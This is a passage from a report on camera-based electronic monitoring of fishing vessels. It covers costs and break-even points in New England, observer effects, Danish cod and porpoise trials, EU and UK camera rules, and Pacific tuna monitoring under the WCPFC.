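The detailed counts would cost the sector $262,610 a year, the extra review after failed audits $52,522, and the skimming $216,654. Skimming costs almost as much as counting because reviewers skim far more footage than they count. On an average trip of 34 hours, for example, the crew might spend an hour sorting each of four hauls. At the review speeds recorded in Alaska's longline and pot fleet, counting the discards from one haul takes at most two and a quarter hours, and counting all four could take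 nine. If reviewers count only one haul, skimming the other 33 hours takes about two hours at 16 times normal speed, the fastest rate on the Dutch freezer trawler.

The companies suggested skimming random segments instead of whole trips. If the cost of skimming falls in proportion to the footage watched, skimming a tenth of the footage would save the sector about $195,000 a year, or 16% of the camera program's yearly cost.

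The cost of a camera program can depend more on what reviewers look for than on how much video they watch. Demarest (2020), in *Economic Impacts of Amendment 23 At-Sea Monitoring and Electronic Monitoring Options*, modelled the cost of cameras for the whole New England groundfish fleet. An audit with a 15% review rate would cost $3.5 million a year. Using the video as the catch record, with half of it reviewed, would cost $8.5 million. Reviewing all of the video only to confirm that crews kept their fish would cost $5.0 million. The 2015 estimates show the same contrast, with review costing about $188 per day at sea in the groundfish sector and $37 on the shore-based whiting trawlers.

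Maximized retention does not save money for every fleet. It was meant for vessels that land more than 25,000 pounds per trip (GMRI 2022). When Demarest applied it to the whole fleet and included the cost of dockside monitoring, its cost averaged $3.05 million a year over three years, slightly more than the $2.99 million for logbook audits.

Video review is most expensive at the beginning, when crews are still learning to estimate their discards. In the 2015 comparison, NOAA Fisheries assumed that every trip in the first six months would fail the audit, and that half would fail in the next six. The resulting extra review accounted for 72% of the sector's start-up costs.

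### When cameras become cheaper

A camera system costs money even when the vessel is tied up, whereas a monitor's cost rises with each day at sea. Suppose cameras have a fixed yearly cost *F* and a daily cost *v*, and a monitor costs *o* per day. Cameras become cheaper for a vessel that fishes more than this number of days a year:

break-even days = *F* / (*o* − *v*)

Under the 2015 groundfish figures, the industry would pay a fixed cost of $20,051 per vessel per year for equipment, installation, spare parts, servicing and company management. Review, reports and storage would add $232 per day at sea, compared with $710 a day for a monitor. The break-even point is 20,051 / (710 − 232), or about 42 days a year. Adding the rest of the start-up costs, spread over five years, raises the fixed cost to $29,707 and the break-even point to 62 days. The vessels in the hypothetical sector fished 142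 days a year, so cameras would have been cheaper for them than a monitor on every trip.

If monitors sail on only a share of fishing days, their average cost per fishing day falls in proportion. At the 18% coverage in the 2015 comparison, that average is $128, which is less than the daily cost of cameras even before fixed costs, so cameras would never become cheaper however much the vessel fished. For a vessel that fishes 142 days a year, cameras become cheaper once monitors must cover more than about 53% of its days. The 100% target therefore made cameras much more attractive in New England.

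Demarest's more recent estimates favor cameras more strongly. Cameras were substantially cheaper than monitors for the 95 vessels that fished more than 20 days a year, while monitors were cheaper for the 103 that fished less. One reason may be the assumed servicing schedule. The estimates build on *A Cost Efficiency Analysis for Catch Accounting in NE Groundfish* (2019), in which Demarest, Henry and colleagues assumed that a technician would visit every seventh trip instead of every week.

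Demarest also estimated costs for the 179 vessels active in 2018, which spent about 10,600 days at sea. Monitors on trips without federal observers would cost $5.72 million a year, or about $540 per day at sea. Cameras with logbook audits would also cost $5.72 million in the first year, but $2.01 million in the second and $1.23 million in the third. That averages about $280 per day at sea over the three years, with a third-year cost of about $115. These modelled costs are in 2018 dollars and assume that reviewers can cut the share of video they watch from 50% in the first year to 15% in the third. If crews took longer to learn accurate reporting, the savings would be smaller.

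The whiting estimates drew on trials with working vessels. Camera monitoring cost about $186 per day for trips to shore and $257 for the longer trips, while an observer cost $425 to $450. Whiting reviewers only have to check for discards, though, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a mixed groundfish catch.

### Who pays, and what happened when the money ran out

In New England, a sector hires a company to supply monitors or cameras. Usually, the sector pays the company for its work, including equipment and video review, and NOAA Fisheries pays for approving companies, training monitors and checking the data. A national policy the agency adopted in 2019 divides the costs of camera programs in much the same way.

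The federal government paid for all of New England's monitors when the sector system began in May 2010, but by 2015 it was preparing to make fishermen pay. Jim Ford, a Massachusetts skipper, was lucky to earn $1,500 a day from flounder, and from that he had to pay two crew members and buy fuel. A monitor might cost him $800. Ford said he would tie up his boat rather than pay (Yehle 2015, *Technology buoys fishermen devastated by cod's collapse*).

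Vessel owners became responsible for monitoring costs in March 2016, according to Ardini, Demarest and McArdle, but from 1 July NOAA reimbursed them through an interstate fisheries commission (Mainebiz, 2016). Demarest's figures for the 2018 fishing year also show no monitoring cost to the industry. The Environmental Defense Fund welcomed one such round of NOAA funding in *NOAA’s Inadequate Monitoring Program Furthers New England Fishery Crisis*, but called it a temporary fix. NOAA was then monitoring only 14% of groundfish trips, which the group considered too few to show who was following the rules.

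The plan for 100% coverage revived the argument. The Northeast Seafood Coalition, an industry group, objected that nobody could guarantee permanent federal funding. It also cited the government's prediction that the plan would force owners of small vessels to sell their permits or lease their quota to larger operators (NSC 2020). The break-even calculation supports part of this concern, because a boat that fishes only a few weeks a year gets little benefit from a fixed investment in cameras.

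Demarest found that full monitoring could pay for itself for the fleet as a whole. Managers hold back about 5% of the quota for most species to allow for unreported catch, and full monitoring would let them release it. If every vessel had to pay for a human monitor, the fleet's operating profit would still fall by 4.5% compared with 2018, when the government paid. If vessels could choose cameras, profit would rise by 1.4%, or by 3.7% if the government bought and installed the equipment. But the gains would vary between vessels, and a vessel might need to fish more than 50 days a year before the extra quota covered its costs.

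A subsidy for equipment and installation covers only the early costs. Demarest estimated that it was worth about $17,000 per vessel and cut the three-year cost of logbook audits by a third, but owners still had to pay for review and servicing every year. As in Queensland, public money is easier to find for starting a program than for keeping it going.

The federal government spent about $27 million on developing and introducing electronic monitoring and reporting between 2006 and about 2017, and it still supports new projects. In 2026 NOAA and the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation (NFWF) awarded another 13 grants worth $3.4 million, and the recipients added $4.2 million, according to NFWF's *Electronic Monitoring and Reporting Program 2026 Grant Slate* (2026). These grants help to spread proven technology, but at Demarest's prices $3.4 million would pay for little more than a year of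 logbook audits in the New England fleet.

### Who keeps the video

AFMA and New Zealand's ministry hold and review their own footage. New England sectors instead hire private companies to do this, and NOAA Fisheries can request video to check the companies' reviews. These checks matter because a company that assesses its own customers' logbooks has a reason to be lenient. NOAA Fisheries' *Approved At-Sea Monitoring and Electronic Monitoring Providers for Groundfish Sectors* lists nine approved companies for 2026, four of which offer only camera services.

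For the 2015 comparison, NOAA Fisheries asked the companies to assume they would store everything for five years, the period in which the government can bring a case under the main federal fisheries law. At the cloud price quoted then, one cent per gigabyte per month, storing one year's footage from the 20 vessels would cost about $100,000 for five years, or $20,000 for one year. In 2019 Demarest and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question whether the footage was a federal record, which would have to be kept for seven years. In 2020 the agency set a minimum storage period of 12 months after the end of the fishing season for video held by companies.

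Longer storage also adds to fishers' worries about how others might use the footage. Michelin and Zimring (2020) interviewed more than 30 specialists for *Catalyzing the Growth of Electronic Monitoring in Fisheries*, a report commissioned by The Nature Conservancy. They list privacy and data management among the industry's concerns, and say that most of the industry sees cameras as a compliance tool with clear costs and uncertain benefits.

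A Maine lobsterman argued in court that compulsory GPS tracking of fishing vessels violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Lower courts dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to Marketplace's *When fisheries monitoring raises surveillance concerns* (2026). The outcome does not settle how courts would treat video, because cameras record far more about a crew than GPS does.

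### Do vessels fish differently with an observer aboard?

Between 2010 and 2019, observers and monitors covered 14% to 32% of New England groundfish trips. Managers used the discards on those trips to estimate discards on all the others. Those estimates would be biased if crews behaved differently when nobody was watching, and crews have a financial reason to do so. When leasing quota for cod costs more than the fish will sell for, they can save money by illegally throwing the fish back.

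In April 2019 the regional fishery council had four scientists review four analyses by its technical team (Holland, Kerr and colleagues, 2019, *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses of Groundfish*). The most direct analysis compared trips by the same vessel within 45 days. Because a vessel's trips vary anyway, the analysts checked whether an observed trip differed from a nearby unobserved trip by more than two unobserved trips normally differ from each other.

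Trawlers and gillnetters kept less fish and earned less on trips with an observer aboard. These trips were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference. The reviewers wanted the analysts to adjust for trip length, because a crew that goes home early may still discard fish at the usual rate.

Another analysis used observed trips to predict how much cod a vessel would catch, given its size, location, season and other catch. On unobserved trips, the gap between the predicted catch and the official figures suggested that some cod went unreported. The prediction may have been too low, because skippers may have avoided cod when an observer was aboard. The remaining analyses found that crews on some trips had a financial incentive to discard cod and yellowtail flounder, and that the mix of landed species differed between observed and unobserved trips.

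Holland and colleagues concluded that the four analyses together showed an observer effect and that official figures probably underestimated discards on unobserved trips, though none could show by how much. All four analyses have weaknesses, but they rely on different assumptions, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

*Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* (Duarte and Cadrin, 2024) shows how hard the effect is to measure. Duarte and Cadrin applied five statistical tests to groundfish landings by New England trawlers in 2018/19, when observers covered 14% of trips. Four tests found no significant observer effect. The fifth, a regression that allows each vessel its own average catch, estimated that landings were 38% lower on observed trips.

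One of the four negative results depended partly on chance, because the test compares an observed trip with either the trip before or the trip after it, chosen at random. When Duarte and Cadrin repeated the choice 500 times with the same data, the result was significant 42% of the time. In simulations with a known observer effect, the regression was fairly reliable, but at very low coverage it could miss even a large effect. The four negative results are therefore weak evidence that crews behave the same way with and without an observer. The 38% estimate is uncertain too, because the regression did not account for trip length. The tests also measured landed fish, not discards, so they do not directly contradict the evidence on cod.

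Filming every trip and reviewing random hauls removes much of this problem, because the reviewed hauls then represent the rest. A human monitor on every trip would have a similar benefit.

Cameras remove the bias only on the vessels that carry them. Demarest predicted that under a 100% requirement without subsidies, 121 of the 179 vessels would choose cameras and 58 would choose monitors. If Congress funds less than full coverage, those 58 will again make some trips without a monitor. Skippers who want to hide their discards would then have a reason to choose monitors over cameras, so the unmonitored trips could be the ones where skippers have the most discards to hide.

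## Europe: from voluntary trials for extra quota to mandatory cameras

A New England vessel owner who chooses cameras can save the cost of a human monitor. Most North Sea vessels did not have to carry an observer, so their owners had no such cost to save. The first European governments to try cameras offered extra cod quota instead.

### More cod in exchange for cameras

European cod quotas counted only landed fish, so a skipper with no quota left could keep fishing for other species and throw the cod back. In 2007, vessels landed 24,400 tonnes of North Sea cod and threw back 23,600 tonnes dead, while another 14,600 tonnes went unaccounted for, according to the fishing news site FiskerForum. Ulrich, Olesen and colleagues (2015), in *Discarding of cod in the Danish Fully Documented Fisheries trials*, describe a vicious circle in which low quotas led to hidden catches, which made stock estimates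 unreliable, and scientists then advised even lower quotas.

Denmark proposed that volunteers carry cameras, log all the cod they caught and have all of it deducted from their quota, including fish below the legal landing size. In return, they would get a bigger quota. The proposal grew out of a government program of November 2007 that called for fisheries rules based on incentives, according to *Fully Documented Fishery* (Dalskov and Kindt-Larsen, 2009).

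Six vessels took part in the first trial, from September 2008 to September 2009, and the government doubled their cod quotas. The government intended the increase to equal average discards, according to FiskerForum's *Denmarks fishing trial with cameras*. Doubling is consistent with the figures for 2007, when almost as much cod was discarded as landed.

In 2010 the EU authorized similar schemes in the North Sea and neighboring waters. No vessel could get more than 30% extra quota, and the bonuses together could not exceed 5% of a country's cod quota, a limit the EU raised to 12% in 2011. Denmark set the bonus at 75% of the fishery's estimated discards in the previous year, up to the 30% cap.

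Suppose each vessel in a fishery typically lands 100 tonnes of cod and discards 20. With the bonus, a vessel that volunteers gets a quota of 115 tonnes, which must cover everything it catches. It takes 5 tonnes less cod from the sea than before, but if it keeps the whole catch, it has 15 tonnes more to sell. Much of the extra is small, cheap fish, so the skipper also has a reason to avoid catching them.

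The Danish government wanted a full count of the catch, better scientific data and more selective fishing. Its trial had 22 vessels by 2012, according to the Danish Ministry of Food, Agriculture and Fisheries' *Danish report on Catch Quota Management 2012*. That year, vessels in such schemes did less than 6% of the fishing in the North Sea and the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, but took 36% of the cod.

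The British and Dutch schemes offered the same bargain with different rules. Scotland started with seven volunteer boats. England's annual scheme had 18 vessels in its fifth year, according to the Marine Management Organisation's *2015 North Sea Cod catch quota trials Final Report*. Both countries prohibited volunteers from discarding any cod, whereas Danish and Dutch crews could throw back undersized cod if they counted it.

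That difference changed the reviewers' work. Scottish skippers did not have to log discards, and reviewers watched video of the sorting belt to confirm that no cod went overboard. They also used it to estimate discards of other species. Danish crews showed their discarded cod to the camera in baskets. Dutch crews logged discards without using baskets, and their figures often differed greatly from the reviewers' estimates. After comparing these trials, Ulrich and colleagues concluded that cameras suit a total ban better than a counting rule, provided they have no blind spots.

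### How well Danish logbooks matched the video

The Danish fisheries agency reviewed about 10% of each vessel's hauls. It chose them partly at random but always included at least one of the last five hauls of a trip. By then a skipper knows what is in the hold and may throw back small cod to save quota for larger, more valuable fish, a practice called highgrading.

Ulrich and colleagues compared logbooks with video for 4,105 hauls between April 2010 and November 2014. In half of the comparisons, the two estimates of discarded cod differed by no more than 5 kilograms, and from 2012 almost 90% of the differences were within 50 kilograms. But skippers reported less than 40 kilograms in half of the comparisons, so a difference of 50 kilograms could be larger than the whole entry.

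Their data also show how often skipper and reviewer agreed that a discard had happened at all:

| Who recorded discarded cod | Single hauls in EU waters | Whole trips |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11% | 35% |
| Neither | 50% | 34% |
| Only the reviewer | 32% | 17% |
| Only the skipper | 7% | 15% |

On nearly a third of the hauls in EU waters, the reviewer saw cod going overboard but the logbook recorded none. Some of these mismatches may have arisen because the electronic logbook had no haul numbers and could assign a discard to the wrong haul. Over whole trips, omissions by skippers and reviewers nearly cancelled out. The logbooks were therefore much more reliable for a trip's total discards than for which haul they came from.

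The skippers of two vessels cheated by leaving large quantities of discarded cod out of their logbooks for three months around the end of the 2010 quota year. The agency noticed the mismatch, reviewed more of their video and deducted the missing cod from their quotas. A phone call was enough to restore accurate reporting. When those two episodes are excluded, the difference between skippers' and reviewers' estimates is not statistically significant.

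Skippers and video reviewers could still both be wrong about discards. Scientific observers sailed on 51 of the camera vessels' trips in 2012 and 2013. On trips with discards, the skippers' figures averaged about half of the observers'. Reviewers watched video from 13 of the trips, and their estimates were slightly lower than the skippers'.

Part of the gap arose because skippers and reviewers assumed that a full basket held 22 to 25 kilograms, while observers assumed 30. Nobody had noticed the difference because one institution ran the camera reviews and another ran the observer program. The basket weights explain a gap of 17% to 27%, so other errors must account for the rest. Observers sampled only some hauls and scaled up the result, so their figures were uncertain too.

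### Did the volunteers discard less?

Trawlers with cameras threw back a much smaller share of their cod than trawlers without them, whichever estimate is right:

| Share of cod catch discarded | North Sea 2012 | North Sea 2013 | Skagerrak 2012 | Skagerrak 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cameras, from logbooks | 1% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| With cameras, from observers | 4% | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Without cameras, from observers | 21% | 22% | 54% | 39% |

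The observer figures are based on few trips. Each year, observers sailed on only four trips by North Sea trawlers without cameras and one trip by Skagerrak trawlers with cameras.

The comparison also favors the volunteers, because the bonus was based on the fishery's average discards, so the vessels that discarded the most had the least reason to join. Suppose the bonus is 15 tonnes. A vessel that used to land 100 tonnes and discard 5 could now catch 10 tonnes more, while one that landed the same amount and discarded 50 would have to catch 35 tonnes less. Ulrich and colleagues add that volunteers are probably the skippers who already follow the rules and like working with scientists.

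Changes in what the same vessels landed are better evidence that the scheme reduced waste. After they joined, small cod (0.3 to 2 kilograms) made up a larger share of what many of them landed. The sizes landed by other vessels changed little, and no unusually large generation of young cod had entered the stock, so the volunteers had probably been throwing these fish away before. The data cannot separate the effect of being filmed from the effect of having more quota, which made small cod worth keeping.

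Cameras had a clearer effect on record-keeping. Since 2011, the EU had required its vessels to log discards of more than 50 kilograms of any species, but governments barely enforced the rule. Vessels with cameras made up less than a tenth of those landing cod, yet they logged nearly all the cod discards by weight.

When the extra quota fell from 100% to a maximum of 30%, four of the first six volunteers left. Most of the vessels that joined on the lower terms stayed, but they had chosen those terms. Ulrich and colleagues, who worked for the institute and the agency that ran the trials, acknowledge that the results provide little evidence of how cameras would work if they were compulsory and came with no extra quota.

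### Counting porpoises in gillnets

Some Danish gillnetters accepted cameras without extra quota because they wanted to show that they caught few harbor porpoises. Logbooks could not show whether they did. They record where a vessel fished, its gear and the weight of the catch it kept, and the smallest vessels file only monthly summaries.

*Knowing the fishery to know the bycatch* (Kindt-Larsen, Glemarec and colleagues, 2023) covers 17 gillnet vessels that carried cameras for periods between 2010 and 2020. Reviewers watched video of every haul on 6,139 fishing days and found 525 porpoises in nets without pingers, devices that emit sounds to keep porpoises away. At least one porpoise died on 8.6% of the days.

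The simplest way to estimate porpoise deaths for the whole fleet is to multiply the camera vessels' average deaths per day by the fleet's fishing days. This gives the wrong total if the camera vessels fish differently from the rest. Suppose they use large-mesh nets on half their days, catching 0.15 porpoises a day, and small-mesh nets on the other half, catching 0.03. Their average is 0.09. If the whole fleet uses large mesh on only a fifth of its days, its average is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.054, so the simple method overestimates deaths by two-thirds.

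Kindt-Larsen and colleagues corrected for such differences with a statistical model. In simplified form:

expected porpoises per fishing day = exp(fishing method + place and time)

The fishing-method term includes mesh size, the length of the vessel and its nets, and how long the nets stay in the water. The place-and-time term reflects where porpoises are common. The researchers estimated both from the camera data, then applied them to Danish and Swedish records of the fleet's fishing. Because the exponential function is curved, converting the model's best guess for each place into a number of porpoises and adding up the results would give a total that is too low, so they corrected for this.

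In the western Baltic, where most gillnetters work in similar ways, the model and the simple method gave similar estimates. In the North Sea and the Skagerrak, where vessels and nets vary more, the model's estimates from 2016 onward were little more than half those of the simple method. For 2020, the model estimated 2,617 total deaths if no vessel used pingers, and 2,089 if every vessel required to use them did so and they worked perfectly. The reduction is only about a fifth because the pinger rule exempts most small vessels.

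These totals are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 666 to 6,798 for the lower one. Danish records also lack net lengths and soak times for vessels without cameras, so the researchers filled the gaps with averages from the camera vessels and expert judgment. No model can correct for unrecorded differences between volunteers and other fishers, so the estimates are too low if fishers who knew they caught many porpoises refused to volunteer. Kindt-Larsen and colleagues consider this possible, but think it unlikely that the volunteers changed how they fished for ten years because cameras were running.

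The result matters most in the western Baltic, where the model estimated 862 porpoise deaths in 2020, even assuming pingers worked perfectly. That is about three times the sustainable limit of 282 deaths, calculated with a formula from US law. The estimate's interval, 238 to 3,198, includes that limit. Surveys show no decline in the population. Porpoises may be arriving from the North Sea, or the limit may be too cautious.

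### The discard ban ends the bargain

The EU's landing obligation, phased in from January 2015 and fully in force from January 2019, requires vessels to land their catch of regulated species and count it against quota. Governments could no longer reward volunteers for counting all their cod, because the law now required this of every vessel, with or without cameras. The EU and Norway agreed to end the bonus scheme after 2015.

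The ban also gave skippers a stronger reason to hide discards. A trawler that catches several species together must stop fishing when its quota for one of them runs out, even if it has plenty left for the others. A crew that discards this "choke species" without reporting it can keep fishing. The fishing industry group Europêche was still citing this problem in October 2026, when it asked the EU to revise the ban (Strong 2026, *Europêche calls for landing obligation reform*).

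Inspectors can rarely catch a crew discarding fish illegally. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 367,227 inspections between 2020 and 2024, a quarter of them at sea. With about 70,000 fishing licenses in the fleet, each vessel was inspected at sea once every four years on average. Audits found extensive illegal discarding in several sea areas. *More data for the money* (2019), a review of the Danish cod trial, concludes that cameras are one of the few workable ways to enforce the discard ban.

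The Commission opened legal cases against Belgium, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain for failing to enforce the EU's landing obligation. It closed all five in 2024, citing a new law that would require cameras and tougher penalties. The cameras are not required until 2028, so the Commission dropped the cases about four years before the main new enforcement tool had to be in place.

### Cameras become compulsory

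By the early 2020s, Denmark no longer relied only on voluntary camera trials for cod. It began putting cameras on trawlers that fish for Norway lobster in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, because they also catch cod from a badly depleted stock.

Across the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* requires fishing vessels at least 18 meters long to carry cameras by 10 January 2028 if they pose a high risk of breaking the landing obligation. It exempts smaller vessels, however much they discard, but lets governments offer incentives to vessels that carry cameras voluntarily.

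In July 2026, 18 months before the deadline, the European Commission was still working with the EU's fisheries control agency on a method for deciding what counts as high risk. It had also not yet written the detailed technical rules for the equipment. Until it finishes both, many owners will not know whether they need cameras or which systems would qualify.

The requirement could also weaken before it takes effect. In June 2026, a commissioner announced a proposal to simplify fisheries rules, which the environmental coalition Seas At Risk (2026) feared would mean deregulation. In November, the Commission left a revision of the underlying fisheries policy out of its 2027 work plan, according to Seas At Risk's *NGOs Welcome European Commission Decision to Stick With Common Fisheries Policy* (2026). That makes an early repeal of the discard ban less likely, but the simplification proposal could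 still change the control rules. Because the camera requirement covers only vessels likely to break the ban, any new exemption from the ban could reduce the number of vessels that need cameras.

Britain, outside the EU, has begun its camera requirements with pelagic vessels, which catch schooling fish such as mackerel and herring in open water. Scotland's requirement took effect on 7 March 2026, according to Scottish Government guidance.

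In May 2024, the government announced in *UK fishing industry to benefit from cutting-edge technology* that England planned to start with volunteers and make cameras compulsory later, one fishery at a time. The volunteer phase was meant to give officials and fishers time to learn how the systems worked, according to the Marine Science blog's *And that’s a wrap* (2026). More than a year after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that only one large pelagic trawler had volunteered, though others were taking part in technical trials (*Fishing Vessels*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Unlike the Danish volunteer scheme of 2008, England's was not built around a doubled cod quota.

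In November 2026 the government announced that large pelagic vessels in English waters must have cameras, sensors and position receivers from November 2028, if Parliament passes the rules in time. The fisheries minister, Stephen Morgan, said most of the fleet was already on board (Heath, 2026, *England to require cameras on large fishing vessels to protect marine life*). Scotland's requirement may explain part of the change since 2025, because a vessel that fishes in both countries' waters needs only one system.

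The pelagic fishery is one of five that England has chosen for cameras. It covers trawlers longer than 24 meters, including large freezer trawlers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Fishing Vessels* (2026). The government wants to use the footage for science as well as enforcement, including to record accidentally caught seabirds, sharks and marine mammals.

### Crew privacy and data protection

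Since the first trials, European fishers have objected that cameras filming discards also film people at work. Ulrich and colleagues cite a study suggesting that fishers might prefer to sample their own catch or have a few selected vessels report in detail. Scottish volunteers were highly satisfied with their cameras, but they may not represent other fishers, since people who dislike cameras seldom volunteer.

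Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), footage of an identifiable person is personal data, and anyone who records it needs a legal basis. Consent is a weak basis on a fishing vessel, because a deckhand whose skipper has agreed to cameras may not feel free to refuse. A law that requires cameras provides a stronger basis, but the law must limit the intrusion to what its purpose justifies.

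The 2023 regulation sets out those limits in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims. Cameras should film only the gear and the places where crews bring in, handle, store or could discard fish, and only while crews are working the gear or handling the catch. Nobody should stream the video live. The system should make individuals as hard to identify as possible and anonymize data where necessary. Only the authorities named in the law should receive footage, and only for control and inspection. That would keep it from the public, while New Zealand's politicians are still arguing about public access.

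These limits protect crews, but they could make compulsory cameras less useful to science. Kindt-Larsen and colleagues kept all of their volunteers' video so they could recheck it. The Danish agency deleted its cod footage after three months, and scientists who wanted to see it before then had to visit the agency's building. Under a strict reading of the recitals, researchers could not use compulsory footage to count porpoises unless the authorities extracted the counts for them.

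Data protection also limits what researchers can publish. The porpoise data include faces, vessel names and fishing positions, so the team shares only aggregated figures. Other scientists can rerun the published code, but they can't freely check whether a reviewer missed a porpoise.

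## Pacific tuna fleets: cameras on vessels that answer to several governments

Denmark offered skippers extra cod quota if they carried cameras. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the treaty body that sets rules for the region's tuna fisheries, made governments a similar offer in December 2025. Its new tropical tuna measure allows members a larger longline catch of bigeye tuna if they increase monitoring, which they can do with cameras, according to the United States' *Proposal for Conservation and Management Measure to Implement A WCPFC Electronic Monitoring* (2026). A single Danish agency reviewed the video and enforced the quotas, but a Pacific vessel, its fishing grounds and its port may come under three different governments, which have yet to agree on who should see the video.

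### One vessel, several governments

Suppose a longliner registered in Taiwan fishes on the high seas and in Solomon Islands' waters, then lands its tuna in Fiji. Taiwan, the flag state, is responsible for the vessel wherever it goes. Solomon Islands, the coastal state, controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shores and can make cameras a condition of the vessel's license. Fiji can inspect the catch at the dock. On the high seas, Taiwan is normally responsible for punishing a violation, although another member of the commission can ask it to investigate. If an island country charters the vessel to fish as part of its own fleet, Taiwan is still the flag state.

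Project 93, a review of data needs ordered by the commission, found few gaps in the monitoring of purse seiners, which must carry an observer on every trip. It found several in the monitoring of longliners, which need only 5% observer coverage. The review concluded that cameras could help verify longline catches that count against limits, and record bycatch and discards. They could also show whether crews use the required methods to avoid catching protected animals, and monitor transshipment, the transfer of fish to a carrier vessel at sea.

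The commission's scientific committee considers 5% coverage too low for accurate data. In 2026 it advised that monitoring at least 10% of fishing effort would give reasonably good bycatch estimates for frequently caught species, but that turtles, whales and dolphins would need more. The sampling formula for randomly chosen hauls supports this advice. For a species caught 1,000 times a season, raising coverage from 5% to 20% cuts the typical error from 14% to 6%. For one caught 20 times, it cuts the error from 97% to 45%, which is still very high.

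Low coverage can also leave a problem undetected. PINA's *Earth Island Institute urges WCPFC to require 20 percent observer coverage* (2026) reports that the institute, an environmental group, warned the commission in December 2026 not to treat low numbers of reported dolphin captures as proof of low impact. If longliners caught 20 dolphins in a season, each on a different set, a random 5% sample of sets would miss all 20 about 36% of the time, compared with about 1% for a 20% sample.

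### Trials and permanent programs

The Solomon Islands trial showed that cameras can do much of an observer's work on a longliner. But neither that trial nor the one in Palau helps settle which government should review the video from a foreign vessel.

That question largely doesn't arise for the permanent programs on Australian and New Zealand tuna longliners, because in each country one government registers the vessels, controls the waters where they mostly fish and oversees the review of footage.

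Many of the Pacific's developing countries are at a much earlier stage. At a commission working group meeting in April 2026, small island members said any requirement had to be realistic for them and asked for training, support and a gradual introduction, according to WCPFC's *Chair's Summary Report* (2026). Taiwan, which takes part in the commission as Chinese Taipei and has a large distant-water longline fleet, asked the United States to make sure that programs still being developed or tested could join a regional system later.

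### From interim standards to a coverage target

In 2019 the commission agreed that a regional camera program should verify catch and other scientific data and monitor whether fleets follow its rules. It adopted equipment standards in December 2024, when other tuna commissions already had standards. Dave Gershman of the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigned for the standards, said in Island Times' *Pacific fisheries managers advance electronic monitoring standards but fail on transshipment* that their adoption followed a decade of work.

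For any footage that reviewers use to identify species, the interim standards require cameras to record at least five frames per second at a resolution of 720p, the lower of the two common high-definition formats. Every image must carry the time, location and vessel's identity, and every vessel needs an approved monitoring plan. Much else is only advisory, including backup storage and sensors that detect fishing activity.

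In June 2026 the working group's chair suggested copying some stricter rules from other tuna commissions, in an edited version of the text, WCPFC's *ERandEM EM standards for technical specifications* (2026). One would make backup power compulsory, as the Atlantic commission's standard does. Another, from the eastern Pacific and Indian Ocean commissions, would require the equipment to report almost immediately whether it was recording properly.

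The standards did not settle how much fishing the cameras should cover. In November 2025, the United States proposed a measure in a consultative draft that would have put cameras on every longliner fishing for tuna and similar species on the high seas and had reviewers examine 20% of the fishing effort. Members discussed it the following year as the United States' *Conservation and Management Measure for the WCPFC Electronic Monitoring Program* (2026). US officials said their analyses suggested that less frequently caught species needed 15% to 20% coverage. For turtles, though, the Pacific simulation by Pierre and colleagues suggested that reviewers might have to watch most of the footage.

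Several members objected that putting cameras on every vessel in a very large fleet would be difficult and expensive. In April they suggested equipping fewer vessels and reviewing more of the footage from each. The United States accepted that idea in its draft of 24 August 2026. Under the draft, members would have to reach 10% coverage by 1 January 2028 and 20% by 1 January 2029, but would no longer have to fit cameras to every vessel. They could also use observers to meet these targets, and meeting them would satisfy the existing 5% rule.

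The new draft covers longliners that fish on the high seas or in the waters of at least two coastal states. A vessel that stays within one country's waters would be exempt.

A fleet could reach 20% coverage with cameras on every vessel and light review, or with cameras on a few vessels and heavier review. The two are less equal than they look. If governments draw both the vessels and the sets at random, and vessels make equal numbers of sets, the typical error in an estimated catch is roughly:

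error² = (1 − *r*) / (*rN*) + (1 − *f*)*c*² / *n*

Here *r* is the share of all sets that reviewers watch, *N* is the number of animals the fleet catches, *f* is the share of vessels with cameras, *n* is the number of those vessels, and *c* is the variation in catch rates between vessels, as a fraction of the fleet average. The table applies the formula to a fleet of 100 vessels that each make 100 sets, with *c* = 0.5. In every row, reviewers watch 2,000 sets.

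| Vessels with cameras | Share of their sets reviewed | Error, 1,000 animals caught | Error, 20 animals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 6% | 45% |
| 40 | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 46% |

Putting cameras on only a fifth of the fleet doubles the error for the common species, because an estimate from 20 vessels depends heavily on which 20 they are. The error for the rare species hardly changes, because the sample contains only about four animals whichever vessels carry the cameras.

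Without full installation, the other 80 crews would fish unfilmed, which is a bigger drawback than the statistical error. A government could also choose its best-behaved vessels to carry the cameras. The US draft requires coverage that gives representative information about the whole fleet, but it does not prescribe how to choose vessels.

The proposal is easier to accept because observers count toward its coverage requirement, which also means a fleet could comply without cameras. But a fleet relying only on observers would need about four times the observer coverage that the commission now requires. Longliners that have no spare berth or make trips lasting months would have a strong reason to choose cameras.

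### Who may hold and use the footage

By June 2026, members broadly agreed that the flag state should be responsible for the first review of footage from the high seas, according to WCPFC's *Chair's Summary Report* (2026) on that month's working group meeting. The state could use its own staff or hire a company. The commission manages records from human observers on the high seas in a similar way.

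In comments on the US draft, Taiwan argued for extending the flag state's authority further. It said vessels should carry systems governed by their flag state, because a flag state is responsible for its vessels' compliance and would struggle to ensure it if someone else ran the cameras. The United States added wording that would apply this requirement in coastal waters as well as on the high seas, but bracketed it to show that members had not agreed on it. Under that wording, a vessel could take part only through a national or regional program that its flag state governed or "endorsed", which would allow a program run by island countries if the flag state accepted it.

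Taiwan's argument is strongest on the high seas, where no coastal state has authority. In a coastal state's waters, accepting it would leave that state relying on a foreign government's account of what a foreign fleet had caught there. At the April meeting, members warned that the regional rules must protect Pacific Island countries' interests in their own waters and in charter arrangements. They asked who would own the data, who would have access to it and how it would be kept confidential. The US draft leaves these questions to the commission's general data rules and does not give coastal states a specific right to the video.

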